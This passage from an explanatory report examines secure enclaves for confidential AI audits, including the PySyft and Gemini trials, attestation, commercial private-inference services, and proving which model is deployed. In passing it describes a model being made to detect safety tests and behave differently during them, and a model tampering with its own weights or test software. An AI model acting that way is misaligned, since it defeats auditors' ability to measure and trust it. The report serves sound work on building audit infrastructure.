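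Each organisation ran OpenMined's PySyft software on its own small group of servers. The servers held the organisation's asset, either the model or the questions, and a mock version with the same format but invented content. A researcher studied the mock versions, wrote the evaluation code and submitted it with rules on what data the code could use, how it would run and who would receive the output. Staff at both organisations read and approved the code. The two groups of servers then sent the model and the questions over encrypted connections to an enclave on Microsoft's cloud. The enclave ran the code, returned the results only to the researcher and shut down. Both organisations could read a shared log of every action.

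Beers and Toner put the running time at under two hours. By their own timing, the participants took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, approve and run the evaluation, with everyone on one call. Moving the assets, computing the answers and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of that time. The participants spent nearly all the rest discussing and approving the code.

The 28 minutes don't include anything that happened before the call. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues say one way to assess the method is to measure how long each organisation takes to get internal approval to take part, but they give no figure. At a company with lawyers and a security team, approval could easily take longer than everything else combined.

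The trial also protected less information than a real audit would need to. The researcher could see GPT-2's full architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide, and Anthropic could see the institute's evaluation code, which an evaluator might want to hide. Neither was secret in this trial. The 2026 trial was meant to address both problems.

### The trial with a Google model

On 27 August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had let outsiders run two evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside an enclave. AVERI, a think tank that promotes outside auditing of frontier AI, ran the first with prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI safety institute ran the second with its own prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

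| | 2024 trial | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, proprietary |
| Questions | Five rows of a public dataset | Unpublished prompts from MLCommons and Singapore's institute |
| Enclave hardware | AMD processor with SEV-SNP; Nvidia H100 | Intel processor with TDX; Nvidia H100 |
| Cloud provider | Microsoft | Google |
| Who checked the attestation | Microsoft and Nvidia | Google |

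SEV-SNP and TDX are the enclave features of AMD's and Intel's CPUs, respectively. The model runs mostly on the H100, a GPU, so both the CPU and the GPU have to be protected.

MLCommons took its prompts from its AILuminate benchmark's reserve set, which no model had ever processed. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The suppliers had written them under non-disclosure agreements, and most members of MLCommons' own working groups had not seen them. Beers and Toner suggest that if such prompts stay secret, auditors could run private businesses with their test questions as intellectual property.

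The nearest precedent that Trask and colleagues cite is MedPerf, another MLCommons project, which evaluated encrypted models for reading medical images inside the same Google cloud product. They call Flash-Lite "frontier-class", which is generous for the lightest model in a family Google released in 2025, but its weights were a commercial secret.

### The procedure

Before they start, the developer gathers the weights and the inference code, which is the program that runs the model. The evaluator gathers its prompts and its evaluation code. The procedure then has seven steps:

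1. Launch: one party starts an enclave at a cloud provider and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other privilege.
2. Attestation: each party asks the enclave for a signed fingerprint of its software and checks that it matches the software they agreed on.
3. Mock interface: if the two sides' code has to fit together closely, each can upload a fake version of its model or test for the other to practise on. For a model that simply takes in text and returns text, it's enough to name a standard interface.
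4. Upload: each party sends in its confidential material and its code, with any secret passages blacked out.
5. Approval: each party reads the other's redacted code. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
6. Execution: the enclave runs the approved code on the model and the prompts.
7. Release: the enclave sends the result to one party or to both, as they chose when they submitted the code.

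In AVERI's evaluation, the enclave returned Gemini's responses, which AVERI decrypted so that its own staff could judge whether each one was acceptable. In the paper's general diagram, by contrast, only overall scores leave the enclave. Returning the responses suits safety tests, where a person often has to decide whether an answer is dangerous, and the developer gives up little because it already sells responses to customers.

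The evaluator can also see the result of every run. Trask and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues (2025), who found that one developer tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the best performer. An enclave alone wouldn't prevent this, but an evaluator that received all 27 results could publish them if its contract allowed.

### Checking what the enclave runs

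An enclave keeps the cloud provider from reading its memory, but it doesn't stop the software inside from copying the prompts and sending them away. Both sides therefore need to know exactly what that software is, from the firmware up to PySyft.

The first part of the answer is measurement, or taking a fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads. The firmware fingerprints the operating system before handing over control, the operating system does the same for the next layer, and so on. The chip signs the whole series. Because each layer is recorded before it runs, a doctored layer can't remove the evidence that it was loaded.

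An attacker could show the evaluator a genuine report from an uncompromised machine but receive the prompts on another. To prevent this, the enclave creates a new pair of encryption keys each time it starts and includes the public key in the signed report. The evaluator uses that key to set up the connection, so only the machine that produced the report can read what the evaluator sends.

Reproducible builds then connect the fingerprint to source code that people can read. An evaluator can rely on anyone it trusts to rebuild the software. If someone has substituted different software, one honest rebuilder can expose it by publishing the mismatch. The firmware inside the chip remains closed, but Trask and colleagues point out that every customer gets the same firmware, so a cloud provider can't give one evaluator a special version. An evaluator can also reject firmware older than a version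 it chooses.

Fingerprints taken at loading don't record what happens afterwards. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that accepts remote logins, where an administrator could wait until the evaluator has checked the fingerprint, then log in and change the code. The operating system inside the enclave therefore has to run without remote login, keyboard or screen, and its applications can have only limited ways to send messages out.

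This example makes it hard to accept Trask and colleagues' speculation, near the end of the same paper, that if a model under test tampered with its own weights or the test software, the fingerprint would stop matching and the enclave would halt at once. Changes made in memory after loading would go undetected unless something kept taking new fingerprints, and the paper describes no such mechanism.

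### Code that neither side wants to show

Unlike the two millionaires, the parties to an audit may not want to show each other all of their code. The evaluator's code can be as sensitive as the developer's, because it shows what the evaluator is looking for.

Trask and colleagues get around this by breaking the code into smaller pieces. Even a secret program is ultimately built from ordinary operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that open-source libraries like PyTorch provide. Only the arrangement of these operations is secret. So the developer redacts the sensitive passages, and a tool called syft-restrict confirms that they use only operations on an agreed allow-list. If nothing on the list can send data over a network, or write it somewhere from which it would be sent, the hidden code can't leak the prompts.

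The evaluator's list has to be stricter and also exclude operations that could expose the developer's property, because the evaluator receives the result. A hidden script that copied the weights into the result would steal the model without opening a network connection. Such operations are harder to define, since almost any program normally copies numbers from one place to another.

The allow-list controls where data can go, but not how the model behaves. Hidden code could still detect a safety test and make the model refuse more often than it does for customers, much as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests and lowered emissions during them.

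### How far AVERI had to trust Google

Isaac and colleagues write in their announcement that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" and that cryptography can verify this. But the technical paper lists three places where the Gemini trial fell short of the design, and in each of them AVERI had to rely on Google.

AVERI could not check all of the code that ran the model. Gemini's inference code uses proprietary operations that don't appear in any open-source library, and the team decided that replacing them would take too much engineering for this project, so those parts could not be read or put on an allow-list. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it. Attestation can still show that a fixed program ran, but not that the program did nothing improper with the prompts. The Gemini server exchanged data with other software in the enclave through Unix domain sockets, which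 connect programs on the same machine without using a network. If the operating system also denied the server any network connection, the unread code would have had great difficulty sending anything out.

That makes the operating system important, and AVERI could not fully check it either. It is part of Confidential Space, Google's cloud product for this kind of work. Google publishes the source code and the expected fingerprints, and outsiders have validated the process that produces one from the other. But each build also uses private signing keys, so an outsider who rebuilds the system from source won't get an identical copy. AVERI could confirm that the enclave was running the version Google had published, but it had to rely on Google and the outside validators for the claim that this version came from the published source.

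Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, although the design calls for each participant to verify it independently rather than rely on a central service. A false confirmation from Google could therefore have made altered software look genuine. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this increases the trust placed in Google.

These concessions matter more because Google ran the cloud and also owned Gemini, the model whose owner AVERI wanted to keep from seeing its prompts. An enclave's protection assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't conspire against its users, which is reasonable when the cloud provider is neutral. Here, even if everything else had worked as designed, AVERI would have been relying on Intel and Nvidia alone to refuse to help Google. With the three shortcuts, Google might not have needed their help. A cloud provider also has physical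 access to the machines, and researchers have broken earlier enclaves by inducing hardware faults or by picking up indirect signals from the chips.

None of this suggests that Google looked at the prompts. It had little reason to cheat on a test of an older, small model, and would have risked a great deal by doing so. The enclave also protected the prompts better than ordinary access, where one careless logging setting can put an evaluator's prompts into the next round of training. To get them out of the enclave, someone at Google would have had to deliberately alter the operating system, fake the verification or hide a transmission in the model's code. The trial is therefore good evidence that an enclave can prevent accidental leaks, but much weaker evidence that it can stop a developer that sets out to cheat.

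Google's own secrets were better protected. The weights stayed in Google's cloud, and AVERI controlled none of the machines and received only text. Google did reveal a little about the model's size by naming the hardware, a machine with one H100 and 80 gigabytes of GPU memory. If the whole model fitted into that memory at two bytes per parameter, it has fewer than 40 billion parameters. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave services and calls the same idea a "verifiable clean room", warns that even the size of a model's weights can be highly sensitive.

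The people who found the arrangement acceptable also took part in it. Staff of AVERI, MLCommons, Singapore's institute and Google wrote the paper together, and its first author is affiliated with both Google and OpenMined. They deserve credit for publishing the shortcomings, but an evaluator more hostile to the developer might not have accepted them.

Most of the remedies are known. In 2024, the enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, so neither Anthropic nor the UK institute controlled the hardware, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues note that anyone could run the service that checks the attestation. An evaluator could insist on a neutral cloud, or at least on an independent check of the attestation. Google would find a neutral cloud hard to accept, because it would have to put Gemini's weights on a competitor's machines. A developer that already rents its computing could accept one more easily.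 Making the operating system reproducible and rewriting the proprietary parts of the inference code would take engineering time, and Trask and colleagues list both as future work.

### What it cost

Trask and colleagues say the enclave slows computation by less than 5%, but they did not measure this in the trial. The figure comes from a 2023 blog post by Nvidia, which makes the chip. The 2024 account also cites a figure under 5% without testing it. A small slowdown is believable for a single H100. The 2026 paper doesn't report how many prompts the evaluators used, how long the runs took, what they cost or how Gemini scored.

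Both accounts identify people as the main bottleneck. The 2026 paper says the chief obstacle is no longer hardware but the "procedural overhead and human coordination" that legal agreements and code review require. It cites the 2024 trial for this, but that trial's timings are weak support. Five questions to a tiny model require almost no computing, so discussion was bound to take up most of the call. Running a benchmark of several thousand prompts on a larger model would take far longer, while approving the code might take about the same time.

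The better evidence is how much organising the 2026 trial took. The paper has 30 authors from five organisations, and OpenMined thanks Google's security, legal and engineering staff. OpenMined also lists problems that it says academic work on privacy technology has mostly ignored. Two organisations must connect their systems without opening new holes in their firewalls. Their software has to keep working together even though they may update it at different times. Each has to write code that will run on something the other isn't allowed to show it. None of these problems sounds especially hard, but for each one, somebody at each organisation has to solve it and somebody else has to approve the solution.

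The trial faced an engineering obstacle as well as coordination problems. The team gave up on replacing Gemini's proprietary operations, the programming task that would have done most to let AVERI check the code for itself. It is fair to call coordination the bottleneck in this trial, because the evaluator agreed to leave some code unchecked. A stricter evaluator would have run into the engineering problem first.

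Much of this work should get easier with repetition. Two organisations could reuse a contract, and once both have approved an evaluation script, they could run it again with new prompts or a new version of the model. Participants in both trials wanted something like the lock icon in a web browser, which indicates that a connection is secure without showing users the certificates behind it. Singapore's institute ran its evaluation after AVERI's, but the paper doesn't report whether the second evaluation was easier.

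### Larger models and routine use

Nobody has yet run the method on a model that needs more than one H100. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone of a trillion-parameter model take up 2,000 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of 25 H100s. Trask and colleagues write that frontier models are growing beyond that size. They also cite Schaeffer and colleagues (2026), who found that leaked test questions inflate scores more in larger models. Secret prompts are therefore most useful for larger models, on which the method is untested.

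To spread a model over many machines, engineers would have to put all of them inside enclaves and encrypt the traffic between them. They would also have to look for new leaks. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between processors could reveal proprietary details of the system, even if nobody can read the messages. They also list more mundane questions, such as how to schedule large jobs across a cluster and track their progress, and how the two sides should negotiate the bill.

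Another piece of work is deferred execution, in which the evaluator writes instructions without seeing the model's structure and the enclave later applies them to the real model. Trask and colleagues want it mainly to hide the architecture, but it could also allow deeper tests. Both trials were black-box tests, because the evaluators only sent in questions and collected answers. If evaluators could request computations on the model's activations in the same way, an enclave could support white-box tests without showing the developer the questions.

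The reasons for not using enclaves depend on the size of the model. For a model that fits on a single H100, the hardware is available and two outside organisations have used it. The remaining obstacles are contracts, code review and rewriting proprietary code, all of which a developer could pay for. For the largest models, nobody has yet built the system. Google, OpenMined or another organisation would have to build it first, which Trask and colleagues describe as their next step.

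Nothing in the published accounts indicates that the method has become routine. In March 2026, five months before Google's announcement, the US government's CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined to work on confidential evaluations using PySyft. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the results will inform voluntary standards and best practices, so the agreement doesn't commit any developer to using the method. AVERI has modest aims for its own audit pilots. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that they are meant to take the field "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100". Google calls its trial a pilot and hopes others will build on it, but its announcement includes no promise to repeat the test on a newer model or offer it to other evaluators.

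## The same hardware in commercial products

Technology companies readily use enclaves when their customers want privacy. Apple, Google and Meta each run an AI service that processes phone users' private data inside protected hardware, where even the company's staff should be unable to read it. Like an evaluator with secret test questions, a user of these services sends confidential text to a model on someone else's server and wants it kept private.

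The companies had a commercial reason to build these services. Phones can't run the largest models, and a model on a server needs an unencrypted request to answer it. WhatsApp promises that only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so Meta could not offer AI summaries of messages unless it could run the model without seeing them. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes an enclave as the solution. Cryptographers can also compute on data without decrypting it, but only for simple tasks. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues estimate in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (2025), a review by the security firm NCC Group, that a modern AI request needs millions to billions of times more computation than those tasks.

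Enclaves have also become easier to use. Early ones had little memory and needed purpose-built software. Newer ones can hold a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs ordinary programs, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for requests that need a larger model than an iPhone, iPad or Mac can run. The original servers use Apple's own chips and a stripped-down operating system based on those of its phones and computers. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a request goes through these steps:

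1. The device attaches a single-use credential, which proves that the request comes from a legitimate user but doesn't show which one.
2. The request passes through a relay that another company runs, which hides the device's internet address from Apple.
3. Apple's load balancer, which spreads work across the servers, offers the device a small group of them without knowing who is asking.
4. The device checks each server's attestation against a public log of software releases, and encrypts the request so that only servers that pass can read it.
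5. A server computes the answer, sends it back and deletes the request.

The attestation covers all the code on the server. A server can run only code that Apple has signed and approved for that machine, and nobody can add other code while it is running. Apple also left out remote login, debugging tools and general-purpose logs, so an administrator cannot gain access after a user's device has checked the fingerprint.

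Anyone can read the log. It contains the fingerprint of every release Apple puts into service, and outsiders can tell if Apple removes an entry. Apple publishes the software itself within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if an update is available. A harmful release could therefore run for up to three months before outsiders could examine it, but Apple could not later deny that it had existed.

Outsiders get the compiled programs and, under a limited licence, source code for some key components. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* also describes a research kit that runs a copy of the server software on an ordinary Mac, where researchers can modify it and look for flaws. Auditors and selected researchers got the kit before the public did. Apple offers up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs any code the attacker chooses on a server, and up to $100,000 for a way to run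 code that the attestation doesn't cover. In *PCC* (2024), the security firm Trail of Bits called the design "exceptional" and said it went beyond most other cloud AI services.

This openness covers how Apple treats users' data but not how its model behaves. Anyone with a suitable Mac can inspect the server software, but the research kit comes with demonstration models. To benchmark the model that customers use, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, had to reverse-engineer Apple's software on the phone and gain access to interfaces that Apple keeps private.

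In June 2026 Apple announced that PCC would also run in Google's data centres, on Nvidia GPUs and Intel CPUs, with new models built using technology from Google's Gemini family. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists extra precautions for machines that Apple doesn't own. The company keeps a tamper-evident list of every Google machine in the service, and attestation for components that could leak user data must rest on hardware from at least two independent vendors. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that Google and Apple developed open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders can inspect that layer too. Apple said the full set of protections would arrive gradually during a summer preview, so they may not all have been working from the start.

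### Google, Meta and Microsoft

Google launched Private AI Compute on 11 November 2025. Yagnik's *Private AI Compute* (2025) lists two initial uses on Google's Pixel phones: suggestions from a feature called Magic Cue and summaries of voice recordings. The service runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) puts the infrastructure's capacity at millions of queries per second, which doesn't measure how many people use the private service. The servers that handle requests on their way to the model use AMD's enclaves. The TPUs have protections that Google designed and describes as comparable to those of a typical enclave.

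A phone using Apple's service checks the servers itself, but in the version of Google's service that NCC reviewed, the phone relied on Google to check them. Google's internal systems verify each server's attestation before letting it use a secret key, and the phone accepts any server that can use that key. Google publishes the fingerprints of its programs and said in November 2025 that future releases would let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

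Anderson and colleagues spent 100 person-days on the service between April and September 2025, including time to write the public summary. They did not examine the AMD-based enclave platform or the phone apps. They concluded that the design gives users strong protection against a rogue employee. But Google as a whole could still expose users' data, for example by authorising a modified server that sends copies elsewhere. They considered this unavoidable, because whoever builds the hardware that runs the model can always add a way to extract the data.

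In April 2025, Meta announced Private Processing, which summarises unread WhatsApp messages and suggests wording for new ones. It combines AMD's enclaves with Nvidia's H100 GPUs. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), Cloudflare keeps the log of approved software that a user's device checks the servers against, and Fastly runs the relay that hides the user's IP address. Meta designed the system to resist attacks by insiders, suppliers and malicious users. Meta (2026) describes a later use of enclaves, in a WhatsApp scam alert. The alert runs entirely on the phone, and an enclave combines usage signals from many phones into anonymous statistics.

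| | Apple | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Introduced in 2024; extension to Google's cloud announced in June 2026 | Launched in November 2025 | Announced in April 2025 |
| Users | Owners of recent iPhones, iPads and Macs | At first, owners of Pixel phones | WhatsApp users who choose the AI features |
| Attackers considered | Insiders; experts with physical access to a server | Insiders; hackers who exploit software or hardware flaws | Insiders; suppliers; malicious users |
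| Who checks the servers | The user's device, against Apple's public log | Google's internal systems | The user's device, against Cloudflare's log |
| Outside review | Early access for auditors, then a public research kit and rewards | NCC Group, 100 person-days | NCC Group, 115 person-days; Trail of Bits, 12 weeks |

The figure for NCC's review of Meta's system comes from CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks*.

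Other companies sell protected access to a model directly. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describes Microsoft's confidential inferencing service, which runs a language model inside an enclave. The service publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software and the standing instructions, and outsiders can check the service's attestation against this policy.

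The AI developer Cohere goes further with its product Model Vault Encrypted. Cohere's *Security Model* lists the company itself, along with the cloud provider, among the parties that the customer does not have to trust. Customers can audit the open-source process that builds the enclave's software, and Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* names an Intel service as the independent checker of the attestation. Some of the hardware vendor's firmware remains closed, but the product is still an excellent starting point for an evaluator.

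### Designs without a service

The developers of the most advanced models have so far published plans rather than comparable products. In June 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) released *Confidential Inference Systems*, a paper on design principles and security risks. The design is meant to protect both users' data and Anthropic's model weights. In a system of this kind, the weights stay encrypted until they are inside the enclave, so a thief would have to defeat the same protections that guard users' requests. This gives a developer a reason to build such a system even if customers don't ask for it.

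*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Microsoft and OpenAI were working on confidential computing for Microsoft's cloud, and Amazon and Anthropic for Amazon's. Gekker and colleagues find growing demand from governments and regulated industries, and say that a few customers already refuse to buy without this protection. They consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, who ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security priorities but did not include it in their list of the ten most cost-effective. The paper discloses that Gekker and two co-authors work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI developers and could profit from some of the paper's recommendations.

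Gekker and colleagues call the gap between demonstrations and working systems "substantial", and most of their examples are problems of daily operation. A company has to manage encryption keys for a large fleet of servers and fit attestation into its software release process. It also has to monitor machines whose contents it can't see and work out how to investigate faults without opening the enclave. Apple, Google and Meta have all had to work around these problems.

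The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* puts the chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private services by mid-2027 at about 70%. It also predicts that the design will eventually become the normal way to use AI online. If this one person's forecast is right, the developers auditors most want to examine will be running the hardware that secure audits need anyway.

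### How far the comparison holds

The products undermine the claim that enclaves are too immature for a live AI service. Google runs its latest Gemini models in a system of many machines that verify one another and encrypt the traffic between them. OpenMined's team had not yet solved a similar problem for evaluations. The companies also accepted some of the burdens that make audits unpopular. They let outside security firms study their systems for months, and Apple published software that it would normally keep private.

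Apple put its service on machines belonging to Google, a rival. As a customer, it obtained open-source host software and attestation that doesn't depend on Google alone. In the Gemini trial that August, AVERI, which wasn't a customer, had to accept a report that Google both signed and verified.

An evaluator whose tests consist only of questions and answers needs little more than a customer does. If a developer already sells access to its model through an enclave that customers can check, the evaluator could send secret questions through the same service and grade the answers on its own computers. Neither side would have to show the other any evaluation code, and the developer would have almost no extra costs. This would cover only the released model with its ordinary safeguards. To test an unreleased model, or one without refusal training, the evaluator would need the developer to load that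 version into the same system.

Critics of the comparison can point out that the operator of a commercial service writes all the code and can choose what to publish. In a deeper audit, the evaluator brings its own secret program, and the developer must make sure it can't extract the weights. WhatsApp users don't need to read a model's activations or compute gradients, and none of these companies describes a way to do so. Experience with private chat services is therefore weak evidence of how hard white-box audits are inside an enclave.

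The models may also be smaller than the ones auditors care about most. This objection is weaker now than it was in 2024, because Apple intends the models on Google's cloud for its most demanding tasks, and Google advertises its most capable models. Neither company discloses the models' sizes, so outsiders can't tell how close the models are to the frontier.

Commercial services also destroy their records on purpose. Apple's servers delete each request after answering it, and Apple built them without general-purpose logs so that nobody could reconstruct what a user asked. But an auditor needs a lasting record of which model ran, on which questions and with what result. The enclave could sign such a record before shutting down, but the developer would have to add that feature.

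NCC found that Google's system protects users from a dishonest employee but not from a decision by Google itself. Most customers can accept this, because a company that secretly read its users' messages would risk its reputation and gain little from any one user. But an evaluator needs protection from the company as a whole. The designs of Apple and Cohere are therefore better starting points for evaluators than Google's 2025 version, because the user or an independent service does the checking.

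### Mistakes in the software around the enclave

A genuine chip and a valid attestation don't guarantee a secure system. Trail of Bits found 28 problems in Meta's service before launch and rated eight of them high in severity in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025). The firm explains several of the problems in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026).

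In one case, the server read some of its settings after the chip had taken the software's fingerprint. A dishonest Meta employee could have used a setting to load a program that copied every message, and the attestation would still have looked correct. In another, the fingerprint left out the tables that describe the attached hardware to the operating system. An attacker could have supplied false tables describing a fake device with permission to read the protected memory.

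Two other flaws concerned the attestation. To check that the chip's firmware was up to date, users' devices relied on the version the firmware reported, which an attacker who controlled the firmware could falsify. The attestation report also contained no fresh number from the user's device, so someone who broke into a single enclave once could have replayed its old report from a fake server anywhere, and users' devices would have sent their messages to that server.

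Before the launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems and partly fixed four. It gave reasons for leaving the other eight, which were minor. Trail of Bits concluded that the flaws came from how Meta had built its system rather than from the basic idea of an enclave, and expected other teams to repeat them.

Meta could justify two long security reviews because one system would serve a vast number of people, but nobody is likely to pay for the same scrutiny of an audit enclave that one evaluator will use for a week. Evaluators would do better to adopt software that a commercial service has already put through such a review and check only the parts that differ.

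### Attacks on the hardware

An attacker with physical access to a machine has more options. An enclave's processor encrypts the data it writes to memory, but an attacker can insert a small device into the connection between the two and record or alter what passes through. In 2025 researchers published physical attacks on both AMD's and Intel's enclaves, which Trail of Bits discusses alongside its audit of WhatsApp. The most damaging result would be the theft of a chip's signing key, because the thief could then produce valid attestation reports for a machine with no protection.

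Nvidia's GPUs have weak points of their own. The H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory, as Meta acknowledges in its white paper, and relies for protection on the memory being in the same package as the processor. When a model needs several of these GPUs, data also travels between them unencrypted. For protection, Meta counts on the link's speed and the lack of commercial equipment to tap it. Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation can encrypt the link, and Google's machines for Apple use Blackwell GPUs, so this weakness should matter less for large models in future. A GPU's security also depends on the CPU beside it, because the software that checks the GPU and opens an encrypted channel to it runs in the CPU's enclave. An attacker who breaks into that enclave can read the data on its way to the GPU.

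These attacks require physical access to the machine, or to its parts before delivery. The most likely attackers are data-centre staff, people in the supply chain and the owner. AMD doesn't promise protection against some kinds of attack, including certain side-channel attacks, in which another program on the same machine infers secrets from traces such as timing. Trail of Bits notes that AMD's design doesn't fully protect against advanced physical attacks either. The chip's buyer has to deal with the attacks it doesn't cover.

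The operators have responded with physical security and record-keeping. Meta limits which CPUs its system will trust, so a key stolen from a chip bought and taken apart at home should be useless. Apple photographs the components of each server at high resolution, seals the server with a tamper switch and checks it again at the data centre. An outside observer monitors the process. All three services also hide who is sending each request, so an attacker who had compromised one server would see a random sample of requests and could not direct a chosen person's data to it.

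That last defence depends on having many users, so it doesn't protect an evaluator working on a dedicated machine, where the developer knows which server is running the test and when. An evaluator who sent questions through a busy commercial service would regain some of this protection, as long as neither the account nor the questions revealed the evaluation.

The danger from physical attacks therefore depends on who controls the building the machine is in. If the enclave runs in the developer's own data centre, the developer, who would like to see the evaluator's questions, owns the hardware and has unlimited time to attack it. Chip makers don't promise to stop an attacker in that position. In a neutral data centre, the developer would have to bribe or infiltrate another company's staff to reach the machine. Moving the machine there protects the evaluator but puts the developer's weights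 at some risk.

Splitting control is a possible compromise. Apple's arrangement with Google relies on hardware from more than one vendor, so that a single dishonest company can't fake the whole attestation. A developer that insisted on keeping the machine on its own premises could instead copy the procedure in Apple's own data centres. The evaluator, or an observer both sides trust, could watch technicians inspect and seal the server, then guard it until the test was over and the enclave had erased the questions. Doing this for one machine over a few days would cost little compared with the reviews that Google and Meta paid for.

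## Proving that the audited model is the one in use

An enclave can protect a model and a test while the test runs, but the audit result is useful only if it applies to the model customers get afterwards. Suppose a developer submits a chatbot for audit in March, and it refuses 99% of requests for help with weapons. In April, to save money, the developer starts sending some customers to a smaller model that refuses less often. Or the developer keeps the same model but rewrites its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before each conversation) in a way that makes it more compliant. In both cases, the audit report describes a product that some customers no longer get.

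*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists several ways a developer could run a cheaper version of the audited model under the same product name: storing the weights with less precision, skipping some of the model's layers, dropping the earlier parts of a long conversation, or cutting short the reasoning the model does before it answers. Customers see only the text. One statistical test compares a service's answers with those of a known model, but Song cites research by Cai and colleagues in which the test failed when the company substituted another model for 20% of requests or fewer.

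Ordinary records don't prove which model is in use either. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* (2026) gives the example of Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosting models, which doesn't log requests unless the customer turns logging on. Even then, the log shows the inputs and outputs but not which weights produced the outputs.

### Fixing the model in advance

A cryptographic commitment is a short value that someone publishes to fix a choice of secret data. It has to be binding, so that its maker can't later claim to have chosen different data, and hiding, so that nobody can work out the data from it. A simple way to make one is to run the data, together with a random number, through a function that produces a fingerprint:

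commitment = fingerprint(weights, system prompt, random number).

If the developer in the example had published this value with the March audit, the fingerprint of the smaller model used in April would not have matched it. Changing one word of the audited model's system prompt would also have caused a mismatch. Separate commitments for the weights and the prompt would show which of the two had changed.

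A commitment doesn't prove by itself which model is in use, because the developer could publish one model's fingerprint and run another. Someone has to check that the published fingerprint matches the model answering customers. An investigator with access to the servers could do this by recomputing the fingerprint. Without that access, the check could rely on an enclave's attestation or a mathematical proof from the developer.

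### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to connect the audit to each later answer. Their procedure works like this:

1. Preparation, if the model is too big for the audit enclave: the developer loads the model into an enclave that compresses it. The enclave signs a statement that the small version, with one fingerprint, came from the full version, with another.
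2. Loading: once the developer and the auditor have checked a new enclave's attestation, they send in the encrypted model and the encrypted test.
3. Testing: the enclave runs the test in a sealed-off area, so that neither side's code can interfere with the measurements, and produces a single overall result.
4. Publication: the enclave signs a record that ties the fingerprints of the model and the test to the result. The record goes into a public log, and the enclave shuts down.
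5. Service: the developer runs the model for customers in another enclave. This enclave downloads the audit record, takes the fingerprint of the model it has received, and stops if the two don't match.
6. Checking: each answer arrives with a signed statement that links the model, the user's prompt, the answer and the audit result. The user can compare it with the public log.

The smaller model in the example would fail at step 5. The last step also lets users challenge the auditor. Someone who gets a dangerous answer from a model with a good score can take the signed statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

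Schnabl and colleagues tried the audit on Amazon's Nitro enclaves with the public 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which they compressed to 4 bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, covering multiple-choice questions, summaries and toxic language.

| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | No enclave, 4 processor cores | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
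| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same processor without one, though it was only about 10% slower. Most of the extra cost came from renting a machine twice as large, because the enclave could use only half of its cores. The paper gives the overhead compared with a GPU as 21.7 times, but at its own prices the enclave cost about 48 times as much. The lower figure fits the processor without an enclave.

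Memory was the tighter limit because these enclaves have no permanent storage, so everything has to fit into working memory. The team therefore compressed the model. Accuracy was 7.5 points lower than in the GPU run, which also allowed longer inputs. This drop is a reason for caution about step 1, because the signed statement shows that the small model came from the large one, but not that the two behave alike. A safety audit of the small model could miss a problem in the large one, and the toxicity results can't rule that out, since the difference was only 12 bad answers in 500 against 13.

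Better hardware has removed much of this problem. Schnabl and colleagues expected an enclave with a GPU to reduce the overhead to about five times, and the 2026 Gemini trial ran a commercial model in one. Step 5 is harder because the developer must also serve its customers from enclaves. Apple, Google and Meta already do so for some products.

In this trial, users would have had to trust Amazon as both hardware vendor and cloud provider. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several vendors' enclaves, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. But a flaw in any one enclave could then leak the model's weights and the audit questions.

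### The same idea for grant applications

The published procedure fingerprints the model and its code, so a system prompt that the developer keeps elsewhere could still change unnoticed. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* closes this gap in a design for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant proposals. Applicants shouldn't see the scoring rules, or they would tailor their proposals to the model, but a rejected applicant may want evidence that the agency applied the same rules to everyone.

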